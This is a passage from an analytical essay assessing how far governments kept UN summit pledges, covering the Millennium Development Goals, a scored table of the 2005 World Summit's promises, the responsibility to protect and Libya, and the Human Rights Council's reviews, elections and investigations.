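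He explains these dates by noting that many of the targets were older than the summit. Leaders had set ten-year goals for children's health in 1990, and several UN agencies had begun a campaign in 1998 to halve malaria by 2010. Officials writing the list in 2001 drew on causes that already had supporters, staff and programmes. An indicator that was already improving when officials chose it could therefore look like a success of the goals.

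McArthur and Rasmussen object to judging the goals by the date of the first change. Suppose a country's child mortality falls by 2 per cent a year in the 1980s, 1 per cent in the early 1990s, and 4 per cent from 2005 onwards. If progress begins to recover in 1995, Friedman's reasoning gives the goals no part in the recovery. But the recovery could have stopped at 2 per cent, so the rise to twice that rate still needs explaining. They also criticise his use of HIV prevalence, the share of people who carry the virus, because it does not measure whether those people survive. Treatment tends to raise prevalence by keeping infected people alive.

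Friedman's dates are also inexact because, as he acknowledges, statisticians estimated many of the yearly figures by interpolating between surveys. Such data can't reliably distinguish a break in 2000 from one in 2001, yet that difference decides whether an indicator counts for or against the goals.

The two studies are compatible despite this dispute. Friedman has good evidence that the goals did not start the faster fall in child deaths, but he allows that they might have sustained it or prevented a slowdown. McArthur and Rasmussen show that the faster fall lasted long enough to matter a great deal. Africa fits this reading best. Its annual progress on child mortality was more than two percentage points faster after 2000 than in the 1990s. An earlier study by Fukuda-Parr and colleagues, which McArthur and Rasmussen summarise, found that most African countries had sped up on 16 of 25 indicators.

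Economic growth is a rival explanation, and neither study rules it out. Friedman points out that aid was small relative to the world economy. But an explanation based on growth alone would have to account for why the same countries made much faster progress on child survival and primary schooling than on drinking water over the same years.

The support each target received is a more convincing explanation of that difference. The water and hunger targets had numbers and deadlines, as the child mortality target did, but access to water grew no faster than before, and 169 million more people were undernourished than if the 1990s trend had continued. Health had the Global Fund, large private donors, rising public spending and researchers who debated results in medical journals. McArthur and Rasmussen ask which institutions, if any, had the same responsibility for hunger and sanitation. Targets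 seem to have helped mainly where an organisation with money took responsibility for them.

### Whether the targets were fair

Other critics accepted that measurement was useful but thought the targets badly chosen. Clemens, Moss and Kenny, in *The Millennium Development Goals, Aid Targets, And The Costs Of Over-Expectations*, warned that the goals would make real progress look like failure. Some countries on course to miss the targets were improving quickly by historical standards, but the goals required a pace that few countries had ever achieved. Experts also estimated that meeting the goals would take tens of billions of dollars of extra aid a year, which implied that enough money would deliver the results on time. Clemens and colleagues feared that when the results did not come on time, voters in rich countries would conclude that aid was useless, and reformers in poor countries would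 lose support.

That fear was reasonable, but there does not seem to have been a general collapse of support for goals of this kind, since governments adopted a longer set in 2015. The criticism of the targets themselves is more convincing, because a two-thirds cut in child deaths was very demanding for countries that had made little progress in the 1990s.

The economist William Easterly argued that the way the targets were calculated was unfair to Africa in particular. Suppose that child mortality falls from 200 to 120 deaths per 1,000 births in one country and from 30 to 10 in another. The first country has prevented four times as many deaths per birth, but it misses the target because it has cut its rate by only 40 per cent, while the second meets the target with a cut of two-thirds. Many African countries started from rates like the first country's, so the region was likely to be judged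 a failure even in years when it was doing unusually well. Measuring progress from 1990 also put countries at a disadvantage if their conditions had worsened in the decade before the promise.

There is still a case for using percentages. McArthur and Rasmussen note that basic vaccines may be enough to bring a rate of 200 down to 160, while a cut from 10 to 8 is likely to need advanced care for newborn babies. Each is a fall of a fifth, but the second may be harder to achieve. No single formula is fair to both kinds of country. Both statistical studies avoid part of the problem by comparing each country with its own past, and on that measure Africa ranks near the top.

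### The promises that stayed off the list

The annex left out the declaration's chapters on peace, human rights and UN reform. Among the omissions was leaders' pledge in paragraph 9 to work towards a world without weapons of mass destruction, particularly nuclear weapons, the only danger in the declaration that could kill a large share of humanity within days. Leaders also undertook to "keep all options open" for achieving this, including "the possibility of convening an international conference to identify ways of eliminating nuclear dangers". A United Nations (2000) press release at the close of the summit mentioned the possible conference among the leaders' commitments.

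The wording did not commit leaders to hold a conference, or even to decide whether to hold one, and a government could keep the option open indefinitely by doing nothing. The United Nations road map did not make the pledge firmer. It listed "an international conference devoted to disarmament" among several strategies, without mentioning nuclear weapons or naming a date, a host or an official to organise it. The same chapter described the UN's permanent forum for disarmament talks as deadlocked.

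There is no known record of governments holding the conference that leaders had in mind in 2000. The General Assembly convened a conference on nuclear weapons in 2017, which produced a treaty banning them. But none of the nuclear-armed states took part, and the treaty grew out of a later campaign about the humanitarian effects of nuclear explosions, so it would be generous to count this as delivering the 2000 pledge.

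Other promises without targets did better than the nuclear pledge, so the lack of a target does not by itself explain its failure. Paragraph 9 also mentions a UN conference on the illegal trade in small arms. That one took place, in July 2001, because governments had already arranged it before the summit. They agreed on a programme of action, with proposals for a meeting every two years and a review in 2006, but could not agree to restrict private ownership or to stop sales to armed groups. Leaders also called on all states to consider joining the International Criminal Court. The court's treaty had 37 of the 60 ratifications it needed by August 2001, and it came into force the following year. Annan had used the summit to collect signatures for various treaties, and 84 delegations signed or ratified at least one.

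Inclusion among the goals did not guarantee progress either. The environmental goal included targets to "integrate the principles of sustainable development" into national policies and to reverse the loss of environmental resources, but did not specify how much or how soon. Indicators measured forest loss, but the targets did not state how much forest governments had agreed to keep. Developing countries lost more than 700,000 square kilometres of forest between 2000 and 2015, and only 37 of 150 countries improved their record on forest cover, most of them slightly.

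## The 2005 World Summit: which promises were kept

Five years after the Millennium Declaration, about 150 heads of state and government met in New York to review it and to reform the UN. On 16 September 2005 they adopted the *2005 World Summit Outcome* (UN General Assembly, 2005), a non-binding declaration of 178 paragraphs on development, security, human rights and the UN itself. Two months later, in *The Development Agenda after the 2005 Millennium+5 Summit*, Martens (2005) drew up a checklist of the pledges. He judged most to be declarations of intent and found few clear deadlines.

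In this one text governments made all four kinds of promise, so the results are easier to compare than results from different summits.

### Twenty-two promises

The table covers 22 promises. All are specific enough to check except the responsibility to protect, which is too important to leave out. The table omits the Millennium goals, which leaders only reaffirmed, and the many paragraphs in which they "stress" or "encourage" something. A promise to negotiate a text or a reform counts as delivered only if governments agreed on one. Several deadlines fell at the end of the Assembly's 60th session, in September 2006.

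| Promise | Kind | Deadline | State today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacebuilding Commission, with a fund and office | Create a body | 31 December 2005 | Delivered: founded December 2005 |
| Human Rights Council | Create a body | September 2006 | Delivered: founded March 2006 |
| Improved emergency relief fund | Create a body | None | Delivered: relaunched March 2006, still making grants |
| Democracy Fund | Create a body | None | Delivered: first grants in 2006 |
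| Ethics office | Create a body | Details by September 2006 | Delivered: opened January 2006 |
| Standing police unit for peacekeeping | Create a body | None | Delivered: at work since 2007 |
| Independent audit committee | Create a body | Proposals by September 2006 | Delivered: at work since 2008 |
| Aid of 0.7 per cent of national income | Reach a number by a date | 2015 | Not delivered: 0.30 per cent in 2015, 0.33 in 2024 |
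| HIV treatment for as near as possible to all who need it | Reach a number by a date | 2010 | Not delivered: just under half had it |
| Double the UN human rights office's regular budget | Reach a number by a date | 2010 | Delivered: roughly doubled |
| Counter-terrorism strategy | Hold further talks | "Without delay" | Delivered: adopted September 2006 |
| Comprehensive convention on terrorism | Hold further talks | September 2006 | Not delivered: no agreed text |
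| Review of mandates older than five years | Hold further talks | End of 2006 | Not delivered: lapsed unfinished |
| Security Council reform | Hold further talks | Progress check by end of 2005 | Not delivered: no new seats since the 1960s |
| Removal of obsolete Charter clauses | Hold further talks | None | Not delivered: clauses still in force |
| Convention on disability | Hold further talks | None | Delivered: adopted December 2006 |
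| Declaration on indigenous peoples' rights | Hold further talks | "As soon as possible" | Delivered: adopted September 2007 |
| Protocol on the safety of UN personnel | Hold further talks | September 2006 | Delivered: adopted December 2005 |
| Definition of "human security" | Hold further talks | None | Delivered: agreed September 2012 |
| Development cooperation forum every two years | Hold further talks | None | Delivered: first met in 2008 |
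| Fair procedures for sanctions lists | Honour a principle | None | Partly delivered: independent review for one list |
| Responsibility to protect | Honour a principle | None | Partly delivered: often reaffirmed, unevenly applied |

| Kind | Promises | Delivered | Partly | Not delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a body | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach a number by a date | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Hold further talks | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
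| Honour a principle | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 14 | 2 | 6 |

Governments therefore delivered 7 + 1 + 6 + 0 = 14 of the 22, or 64 per cent. That percentage would be lower if the table included more of the declaration's principles, which far outnumber its new bodies. The perfect score for bodies also slightly overstates the record. Leaders resolved to "operationalize" a World Solidarity Fund against poverty, but there is little sign that donors ever gave it much money. Even allowing for this, bodies would score well above numbers and principles.

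### What the new bodies owe to the summit

The emergency fund takes up only half a line in paragraph 169, but it may be the most useful item on the list. The old Central Emergency Revolving Fund could lend UN agencies up to $50 million, which they repaid when donors' money arrived. In December 2005 the Assembly added grants, and three months later the fund reopened as the Central Emergency Response Fund, with a target of $500 million. According to allAfrica's *UN Releases $160 Million to Save Lives in 12 Underfunded Humanitarian Crises* (2026), the UN made the latest allocation on 2 October 2026.

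There is some evidence that the fund has been useful as well as delivered. *Pooled funds catalyse funding* (2026), from the Swedish research institute SEI, finds that donor governments often give a country more humanitarian aid after the fund has supported it. The fund's grants may attract the extra aid, but donors and the fund's officials may also be responding to the same worsening crisis.

The Democracy Fund and the ethics office are weaker evidence that the summit mattered, because both would probably have been created without the declaration. Secretary-General Kofi Annan had already set up the fund that July, which is why leaders wrote that they "welcome the establishment" of it. They also asked for details of an ethics office "which he intends to create". Annan had his own reasons to want one, as he was under pressure over corruption in the UN's oil-for-food programme in Iraq. In late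 October, he reported in the UN's *Implementation of decisions from the 2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005) that 15 countries had pledged $42.2 million to the fund and that the ethics office was almost ready.

### Where talks succeeded and where they stalled

After the summit, governments adopted a counter-terrorism strategy but did not conclude a convention on terrorism. The Assembly adopted the strategy on 8 September 2006 and has reviewed it roughly every two years since. The strategy lists measures for governments to take and does not define terrorism, but a convention needs a definition because states would have to prosecute or extradite people for the crime. Governments disagreed about whether the definition should cover armed struggle against foreign occupation and the actions of a state's own armed forces, and the German broadcaster DW reported that the summit declaration contained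 no agreed definition. Leaders promised only to "make every effort" to conclude the convention within a year, and governments still disagree about the definition.

The promise on the Security Council was even weaker. Germany, India, Japan and Brazil had campaigned hard for a larger Council, but as Martens reports, governments' interests were so far apart that they had shelved the reform before the summit began. Leaders committed themselves to "continuing our efforts to achieve a decision", but set no deadline for one. They asked the General Assembly only to review progress by the end of 2005, although PBS News Hour's *U.N. Summit Wraps Up With Prospects of More Reforms* (2005) described this as a pledge to make the Council more representative by then. Pakistan's ambassador, quoted in the United Nations' *Delegations Stress Need to Harness World Summit's Momentum to Implement Crucial Decisions*,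 thought it best not to press even the December deadline, and said that the summit might have achieved more if Council reform had not absorbed so much attention.

A mandate is a decision that requires UN staff to do something, such as run a programme or write an annual report. Leaders promised to review every mandate more than five years old and to take the necessary decisions during 2006. By that May, according to Security Council Report's *Council Responses to Tasks Established by the 2005 World Summit* (2006), the General Assembly had begun to discuss the task, but the Security Council had not officially started on its own 865 active mandates. The review petered out two years later. Most old mandates still have at least one government that wants to keep them, and when decisions are made by consensus, one government's objection is often enough to keep a mandate in place. In 2025 Secretary-General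 António Guterres began a new review of mandates.

The failure to remove obsolete clauses from the Charter is more surprising, since nobody objected to removing them. Leaders resolved to delete the references to "enemy States", meaning Germany, Japan and other opponents of the Allies in the Second World War, and agreed that the chapter on the Trusteeship Council should go. But an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. No government has wanted to start that process just to remove obsolete text, perhaps because it would also reopen the argument about Council seats. Although leaders considered the enemy-state clauses obsolete, the Chinese embassy in Tokyo cited them against Japan in November 2025, during a dispute over Taiwan.

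Most of the talks that succeeded had a draft well under way before the summit, as with the conventions on disability and on UN personnel. Supporters of the declaration on indigenous peoples also gave up on consensus and won a recorded vote in 2007, although Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against.

Outside pressure helped advance the summit's pledge on sanctions. Leaders had called on the Security Council, which can freeze the assets of people it lists as terrorists, to adopt fair procedures for adding and removing names. The Council set up a contact point for complaints in 2006. In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that the European Union had frozen a listed man's assets without respecting his right to be heard. A year later the Council created an ombudsperson, whose work covers only the list connected with al-Qaeda.

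### The aid target

Leaders welcomed the timetables that "many developed countries" had set for spending 0.7 per cent of national income on aid by 2015 and urged the rest to make concrete efforts, but they did not quite promise to reach that level. President George W. Bush endorsed the UN's development goals but not this target, according to the Sun Journal, an American newspaper. UN publicity made the commitments on aid sound firmer than they were. The United Nations' *World Leaders Pledge Wide-Ranging Steps on Poverty, Terrorism, Human Rights, UN Reform* (2005) states that leaders pledged an extra $50 billion a year against poverty. In the declaration, leaders are only "encouraged" by promises from other meetings and by an OECD estimate that aid would rise by about that much by 2010.

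The firm commitment came from the European Union, whose members, Martens reports, agreed three months before the summit to raise their aid to an average of 0.56 per cent of national income by 2010 and 0.7 per cent by 2015. They expected this to raise their annual aid from about €33 billion in 2003 to €92 billion. In 2015 they gave about €68 billion, or 0.47 per cent. France had aimed to reach 0.7 per cent by 2012 but gave 0.37 per cent in 2015. Britain met its own 2013 deadline and wrote the target into law, but cut its aid to 0.5 per cent in 2021.

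Martens also warned that governments would count cancelled debt as aid, which raises the figures without sending poor countries any new money. Creditors had already agreed to write off $31 billion of Iraq's debt. Recorded aid jumped in 2005, largely because of debt relief for Iraq and Nigeria, and then fell back.

Governments also resolved to adopt national development strategies by 2006. It is almost impossible to judge whether they kept this pledge, because the declaration does not specify whether a country's existing plan for reducing poverty would count or, as Martens pointed out, whether rich countries had to write a strategy too.

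### How the disarmament section disappeared

In 2000 leaders had at least resolved to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons. The 2005 declaration has no section on disarmament or non-proliferation (stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries).

In May 2005, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met for a month and failed to agree on how to strengthen it. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers that belong to it promise to work towards giving theirs up. Annan and seven governments led by Norway hoped the September summit would be a second chance. In July, the seven governments sent the Assembly's president proposals for the outcome document, which the Acronym Institute published as *Declaration by the Foreign Ministers* (2005).

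The early August draft contained 21 items on disarmament and non-proliferation. Three weeks before the summit, John Bolton, the new American ambassador to the UN, proposed 750 changes to the 39-page text. Lewis (2005), in *US Proposed Amendments*, obtained the changes to the disarmament section. In one, Bolton struck out a line calling on nuclear powers to reaffirm their assurances not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. In a letter to other delegations on 1 September, he complained that the draft emphasised disarmament "when the true threat to international security stems from proliferation". He also objected to any mention of the treaty banning nuclear tests.

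The Arms Control Association's *Nations Remain Split on Disarmament* (2005) reports that Egypt and other members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, then insisted on keeping disarmament in the text. India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the non-proliferation treaty, opposed any call for all states to join such treaties. Negotiators cut the 21 items to seven and then, on the eve of the summit, dropped those too. A spokesman for the American mission said the United States had offered creative ideas for punishing proliferators, while others "just wanted to talk about disarmament".

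The United States was the most active opponent, but not the only one, and each side preferred having no text to accepting the other's wording. Governments could have put the section to a recorded vote, but that would have broken the consensus on the whole document, and the nuclear powers would hardly have felt bound by paragraphs they had voted against.

Annan called the omission "a real disgrace" on 13 September, the day the Assembly approved the text and sent it to the summit. According to Human Rights Voices' *Resolution on the 2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005), leaders adopted it three days later with only typographical changes. The text was therefore already settled when presidents and prime ministers gave speeches regretting the gap. At the Assembly's disarmament debate that autumn, most states deplored the missing section. The NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks,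 includes Pakistan among them.

Two paragraphs on conventional weapons, one on small arms and one on landmines, stayed in the final text because negotiators had put them under peacekeeping. CRIN, a children's rights network, reported that the August draft had made some progress towards a treaty on the arms trade. That language was removed, but governments began work on such a treaty through a separate resolution in 2006 and adopted it by recorded vote in 2013.

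### The responsibility to protect

The most debated part of the declaration is the responsibility to protect (R2P). Under R2P, a government's sovereignty includes a duty to protect its people from mass atrocities, and other governments should act if it fails. An international commission backed by Canada introduced the phrase in 2001, after the UN had failed to stop massacres in Rwanda and Srebrenica in the 1990s and NATO had bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Security Council's authorisation.

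In paragraph 138, governments accept a responsibility to protect their own populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and to prevent those crimes and incitement to them. They also pledge to "act in accordance with" that responsibility. Much of this was already law under treaties such as the Genocide Convention of 1948.

Paragraph 139 is about everyone else. It has three steps:

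1. Other governments, working through the UN, have a responsibility to use diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means to help protect people from the same four crimes.
2. If peaceful means are inadequate and a government is "manifestly failing" to protect its people, the others are "prepared to take collective action, in a timely and decisive manner". That can include force, but only through the Security Council and "on a case-by-case basis".
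3. Governments intend to help states build the capacity to protect their people before a crisis breaks out.

In the summit's text on the responsibility to protect, governments promised that they "will act" to protect their own people but said only that they were "prepared to" act for others. The Security Council could already authorise force under the Charter, and each permanent member kept its veto. Governments did not adopt the 2001 commission's proposed criteria for deciding when force was justified, its call for permanent members to show restraint in using the veto, or its alternatives if the Council was deadlocked.

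Aid agencies were still pleased. Oxfam's representative in New York called the passage a "historic achievement", according to The Independent's *Annan launches tirade at world's leaders for abandoning disarmament and development*. Security Council Report records that the Council took five months to negotiate a resolution reaffirming the passage. The Council adopted the resolution in April 2006. That August it cited both paragraphs when it approved a UN force for Darfur, in western Sudan, but also sought Sudan's consent. Sudan refused, and a joint force of the UN and the African Union did not take over until the end of 2007.

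### Libya

In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces fired on protesters in Libya, and the protests became an armed revolt. The Security Council unanimously imposed an arms embargo and referred the case to the International Criminal Court. By mid-March Gaddafi's troops were approaching Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and he had promised to show no mercy to those who resisted. The Arab League asked for a no-fly zone. On 17 March the Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, except a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

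Air strikes began two days later and soon stopped the advance on Benghazi. NATO took command and kept bombing for seven months, which in practice helped the rebels win. The rebels killed Gaddafi in October. Rival militias then fought for control of the country, and a second civil war began in 2014.

Russia, China, South Africa and others accused NATO of using a mandate to protect civilians as cover for overthrowing a government. The intervening governments replied that civilians could not be safe while Gaddafi's army was still attacking towns, and that "all necessary measures" covered attacks on that army. This defence is reasonable for the first weeks but harder to apply to the later months, when the rebels were advancing and NATO's leading members showed little interest in a ceasefire that would have left Gaddafi in power.

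Whether the intervention saved lives depends on what would have happened in Benghazi without it. In 2016 a House of Commons committee concluded that the British government had overestimated the threat to civilians and that a limited operation had drifted into regime change. Alan Kuperman, an American political scientist, argues that the rebels were close to defeat in March 2011, so the intervention prolonged the war and raised the death toll several times over. Defenders of the intervention point to Syria, where the Council authorised no intervention and hundreds of thousands died. Neither argument is conclusive, because Kuperman has to assume that Gaddafi would have shown restraint after winning, and Syria had a stronger army than Libya and foreign backers on both sides.

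In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters, and Russia's ambassador cited Libya as a reason. Syria was also a Russian ally and gave Russia a naval base, so Russia might have vetoed the resolution anyway. That November Brazil proposed a compromise, "responsibility while protecting", under which the Council would monitor how governments used any force it authorised. The Council did not adopt it.

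### A principle applied unevenly

Some critics of R2P consider it dangerous because it gives strong states a respectable reason to attack weak ones, and because no permanent member will ever be its target. Others consider it empty. They point to Sri Lanka in 2009, where a UN panel later found credible reports that as many as 40,000 civilians had died in the last months of the civil war, and to Myanmar in 2017, when more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. The Council did not authorise action to protect civilians in either case.

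Defenders reply that uneven enforcement is normal in international politics and that the answer is to apply the principle more often. Gareth Evans, who co-chaired the 2001 commission, accepts that NATO's conduct in Libya damaged support for the principle, but maintains that few governments now claim that mass killing inside a country is nobody else's business. Defenders also stress the peaceful measures, which attract less attention. Their usual example is Kenya, where Annan mediated a power-sharing deal in early 2008 after more than a thousand people had died in post-election violence.

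Defenders of the responsibility to protect (R2P) are right that diplomats now use the principle in their language, but its effect on what governments do is harder to establish. The Security Council authorised force to help civilians in Somalia in 1992, long before anyone spoke of R2P. The Arab League's request may have mattered more over Libya than the 2005 declaration did, and mediators would probably have gone to Kenya without it. Uneven application does not breach the declaration, because the words "case-by-case" leave the Council free to act in one country and not in another.

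Governments adopted the two paragraphs on the responsibility to protect (R2P) in 2005 without a vote, as part of a longer text. In May 2021 the General Assembly voted 115 to 15, with 28 abstentions, to make R2P a permanent item on its annual agenda. China, Russia and Indonesia voted against, although Indonesia's president had called at the 2005 summit for consensus on protecting people from genocide. Indonesia said it still supported the principle and objected only to the permanent agenda item.

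## The Human Rights Council

The Human Rights Council is a body of 47 governments that meets in Geneva to debate human rights, send investigators to particular countries and review the record of every UN member. Governments promised it at the 2005 World Summit and created it six months later. Its twenty years of elections, reviews and investigations provide plenty of evidence about what it changed.

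### What was wrong with the Commission

The Council replaced the UN Commission on Human Rights, which was founded in 1946 and drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In its last years the Commission had 53 member governments and met for six weeks each spring. Governments with bad human rights records had a strong reason to seek a seat, because members could vote down criticism of themselves and their allies. China repeatedly escaped a resolution on its record by winning a procedural motion to take no action. Libya chaired the Commission in 2003. In May 2004 Sudan won another term while its army and allied militias were killing civilians in Darfur, and the American delegate walked out.

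In 2005 Secretary-General Kofi Annan complained that governments joined the Commission to shield themselves or to attack others, and that its poor reputation was damaging the whole UN. Few governments defended the Commission, but its critics disagreed about its faults. The United States objected mainly to the abusers among its members, while China and Cuba objected that it picked on developing countries. The United Nations' *Five Years after Creation, General Assembly Maintains Human Rights Council* (2011) covers a debate in which Israel's delegate called the Commission "notorious" and China's said that selectivity had been its "chronic illness". A British diplomat who attended the Council's first session says in UN News' *Old and new challenges for the Human Rights Council* (2026) that governments still disagree about this.

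### What governments settled in 2006

At the 2005 summit, leaders resolved to create a Human Rights Council but left its size, membership, powers and working methods to later negotiations under the General Assembly's president. Annan had proposed that members should need a two-thirds vote of the Assembly to win a seat. According to *Where do things stand with the 2021-2026 review of the Council’s status?* (Limon, 2021), Annan let governments choose whether the Council would be a principal organ of the UN, on a level with the Security Council, or a subsidiary body of the Assembly.

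The UN General Assembly answered these questions on 15 March 2006 in resolution 60/251, *Human Rights Council*. It made the Council a subsidiary body, which the Assembly could create on its own authority.

| | Commission on Human Rights | Human Rights Council |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 53 | 47 |
| Who elects them | The 54 members of the Economic and Social Council | The whole General Assembly, by secret ballot |
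| Votes needed for a seat | A majority of those voting | A majority of all UN members (now 97) |
| Terms | Three years, with no limit on re-election | Three years, at most two terms in a row |
| Removal | None | Suspension by two thirds of those voting in the Assembly |
| Regular meetings | Six weeks a year | At least ten weeks, over three or more sessions |
| Emergency sessions | At the request of a majority of members | At the request of a third of members |
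| Review of every state's record | None | Every four to five years |

The resolution sets no minimum standard for candidates. Governments "shall take into account" a candidate's contribution to human rights when they vote, and members are supposed to uphold "the highest standards", but each government judges candidates for itself in a secret ballot. The United States wanted the two-thirds threshold and a ban on governments under UN sanctions for abuses, got neither, and voted against the resolution. The resolution passed by 170 votes to four, with three abstentions, according to UN General Assembly records.

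### How the review of each state works

The biggest novelty was the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine one another's records. It began in 2008 and is now in its fourth cycle. Each review has six steps:

1. **Reports.** The government writes a report on its own record. The UN human rights office adds a summary of what UN experts have found and another of what campaign groups and other outsiders have submitted.
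2. **Questions.** The government presents its report at a public meeting in Geneva and answers questions. Any UN member may speak, whether or not it sits on the Council.
3. **Recommendations.** The other governments make recommendations, such as to ratify a treaty or abolish the death penalty.
4. **Acceptance.** The government usually takes three or four months to decide which recommendations to accept. It "notes" the rest, which in practice means that it declines them.
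5. **Adoption.** The Council formally adopts the outcome, including the government's replies.
6. **The next cycle.** The government can publish a voluntary progress report about halfway through the cycle. At its next review, other governments can ask what it did about the recommendations it accepted.

In its fourth review, France received 355 recommendations from 125 governments, according to the Geneva Centre's *Universal Periodic Review Outcomes* (2023). It fully accepted 274 (77 per cent), partly accepted 34 and noted 47. The French ambassador said that France had already carried out some of the rest and faced legal or constitutional obstacles to others.

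The meetings have become crowded. UPR Info, a Geneva organisation that promotes and monitors the process, reports in *The Butterfly Effect* (2016) that governments made about 57,000 recommendations in the first two cycles. That is roughly 150 per review. The average is now about 280, from some 105 governments, according to the foreword to Lane's *The Universal Periodic Review and the UK* (2026). The meeting lasts three and a half hours, so even if the government under review said nothing, each of the others would have only two minutes.

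### What becomes of the recommendations

Most governments accept most of the recommendations they receive in the Council's reviews. Boo, who led Britain's equality commission, puts the average acceptance rate worldwide at 85 per cent, more than twice Britain's 40 per cent in its fourth review. A high rate does not prove much, because many recommendations ask a government only to "continue" or "consider" something. A government that rejects demanding recommendations may also be more honest than one that accepts them and does nothing.

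UPR Info has tried to measure how many recommendations governments carry out after a review. *On the road to implementation* (2012) found that they had fully or partly carried out about 40 per cent after two and a half years. In its larger study, *Beyond promises* (2014), the share was 48 per cent overall and 55 per cent for recommendations that governments had accepted. That study covered 165 countries, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Taking stock*. Eastern European governments did best, and Asian governments had more difficulty.

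The gap between 48 and 55 per cent implies that governments also acted on some recommendations they had declined. If they accepted four fifths of all recommendations, the accepted ones would contribute 44 of the 48 percentage points (0.8 × 55). The other four points would come from the declined fifth, so governments would have carried out about 20 per cent of those. They would then have been nearly three times as likely to act on a recommendation they had accepted as on one they had declined. Acceptance itself did not cause the whole difference, since governments tend to accept what is easy or already planned.

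The headline figure has the same problem, because the studies measure how often a government did what others recommended, whether or not the recommendation was the reason. A government can also be counted as having "partly" carried out a recommendation after doing very little. Particular cases are better evidence. UPR Info reports that the United Arab Emirates set up a human rights department in its foreign ministry because of the review. In 2022 UN agencies published examples from 18 countries where they had used accepted recommendations to work with governments on problems such as torture and trafficking. These cases show that the process has been used, but its supporters selected them.

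### Who sits on the Council

The new elections have sometimes kept out governments with very poor records, but not reliably enough to show that the membership as a whole improved. Sudan and Zimbabwe, both members of the Commission in its last years, did not stand in the first election in May 2006, and Iran stood and lost. Belarus lost in 2007, Sri Lanka in 2008, Russia in 2016 and Saudi Arabia in 2020. But China, Cuba, Russia and Saudi Arabia all moved straight from the Commission to the first Council. Sudan and Venezuela won seats in 2019, Venezuela by beating Costa Rica in a contested race.

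One reason is that governments often have no choice of candidates. Seats belong to regional groups, and a group can agree in private to put forward only as many candidates as it has vacancies. Each candidate still needs 97 votes, so the Assembly could leave a seat empty, but governments rarely want to offend a country that is going to win anyway.

In October 2026 all 15 candidates ran unopposed, according to Xinhua's *15 states elected as members of UN Human Rights Council* (2026). Rights groups said that countries with poor records had won seats as a result, according to the Associated Press' *Human rights groups criticize uncontested election of 15 countries* (2026). Burundi won a seat, although Cuba's delegate had listed it that July among the countries with a Council mandate against them. ISHR, a Geneva group that supports human rights defenders, called the vote "a mockery of an election"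 in *Uncontested vote lands 15 new States at the UN Human Rights Council* (2026). It was the second year in a row without a contest. ISHR counts six such years, but it includes 2008, when Sri Lanka lost to other Asian candidates, so the true number may be lower.

### Suspending Libya and Russia

The Assembly can also suspend a member between elections, and it has suspended two. Libya had won its seat in 2010, unopposed, with 155 votes. On 25 February 2011, ten days into the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi, the Council recommended suspending Libya. The Assembly agreed on 1 March, without a vote, in *Suspension of the rights of membership of the Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2011). Libya got its seat back that November, after Gaddafi's fall.

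Russia's case was far more divisive. On 7 April 2022, six weeks after the invasion of Ukraine and days after the discovery of murdered civilians in Bucha, the Assembly suspended Russia by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. Suspension requires a two-thirds majority, and abstentions do not count, so 93 votes were enough. They made up 79 per cent of the votes counted but came from less than half of the membership. Electing a member to the Council would have required more votes than suspending Russia did. Russia responded by announcing that it was leaving the Council. It stood for election again in 2023 and lost.

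Libya and Russia had few allies when the General Assembly suspended them. Gaddafi had lost the support of the Arab League, and Russia had openly invaded a neighbour. Other members accused of grave abuses, including China and Saudi Arabia, have never faced a suspension vote. The Assembly can suspend a member, but only in a crisis severe enough to make dozens of governments vote openly against another government.

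### Investigations

The Council inherited the Commission's special rapporteurs, unpaid independent experts who each report on a country or a subject. There are now about 50. The Council has held more than 35 emergency sessions in two decades, compared with five in the Commission's history. It has also used formal inquiries much more than the Commission did. One into the Syrian war began in 2011, and another concluded in 2014 that North Korea's government was committing crimes against humanity.

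The inquiry on Myanmar is the clearest case of governments and courts using the Council's work. In 2017 the Council sent a fact-finding mission to investigate the army's attacks on the Rohingya minority, and a year later the investigators recommended prosecuting senior generals for genocide. The Gambia then sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice. In January 2020 the court cited the investigators' reports when it ordered Myanmar to prevent acts of genocide. It is uncertain whether the order protected anyone, because most of the surviving Rohingya had already fled and the same army seized power in 2021.

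The Council can create an inquiry by a simple vote, but it has no budget of its own to pay for one, and the UN is short of money. In June 2025 the High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, told the Council that about 15 reports would not be ready as planned that year. According to Swissinfo's *Cashflow problems affect UN Human Rights Council activities*, they included work on the war in eastern Congo, where the Council had ordered a commission of inquiry only months earlier.

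### Two complaints of selectivity

Critics from opposite camps accuse the Council of treating countries unequally. Israel and the United States object to item 7, a permanent agenda item on Israel's conduct in the occupied territories, while every other country's abuses come under a shared item. The periodic review covers every state equally, as the Council's defenders point out, but that does not explain why one country also needs its own agenda item. Supporters of item 7 say the length of the occupation makes it a special case, though the UN has dealt with other long occupations without giving them their own item.

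China, Cuba, Iran and Nicaragua object to investigations of particular countries without those countries' consent. When the Assembly discussed the Council in July 2026, Cuba's delegate rejected the mandates on eleven countries, including Belarus, Iran, North Korea and Sudan, as politically motivated. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly*, an unofficial machine transcript of the meeting, he also argued that the money would be better spent helping governments carry out recommendations they had accepted. This would leave the Council with only tools that a government can refuse. The charge of political motivation has some merit, since powerful states with many allies rarely face an inquiry, but investigating more of them would be a fairer remedy.

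### The United States leaves

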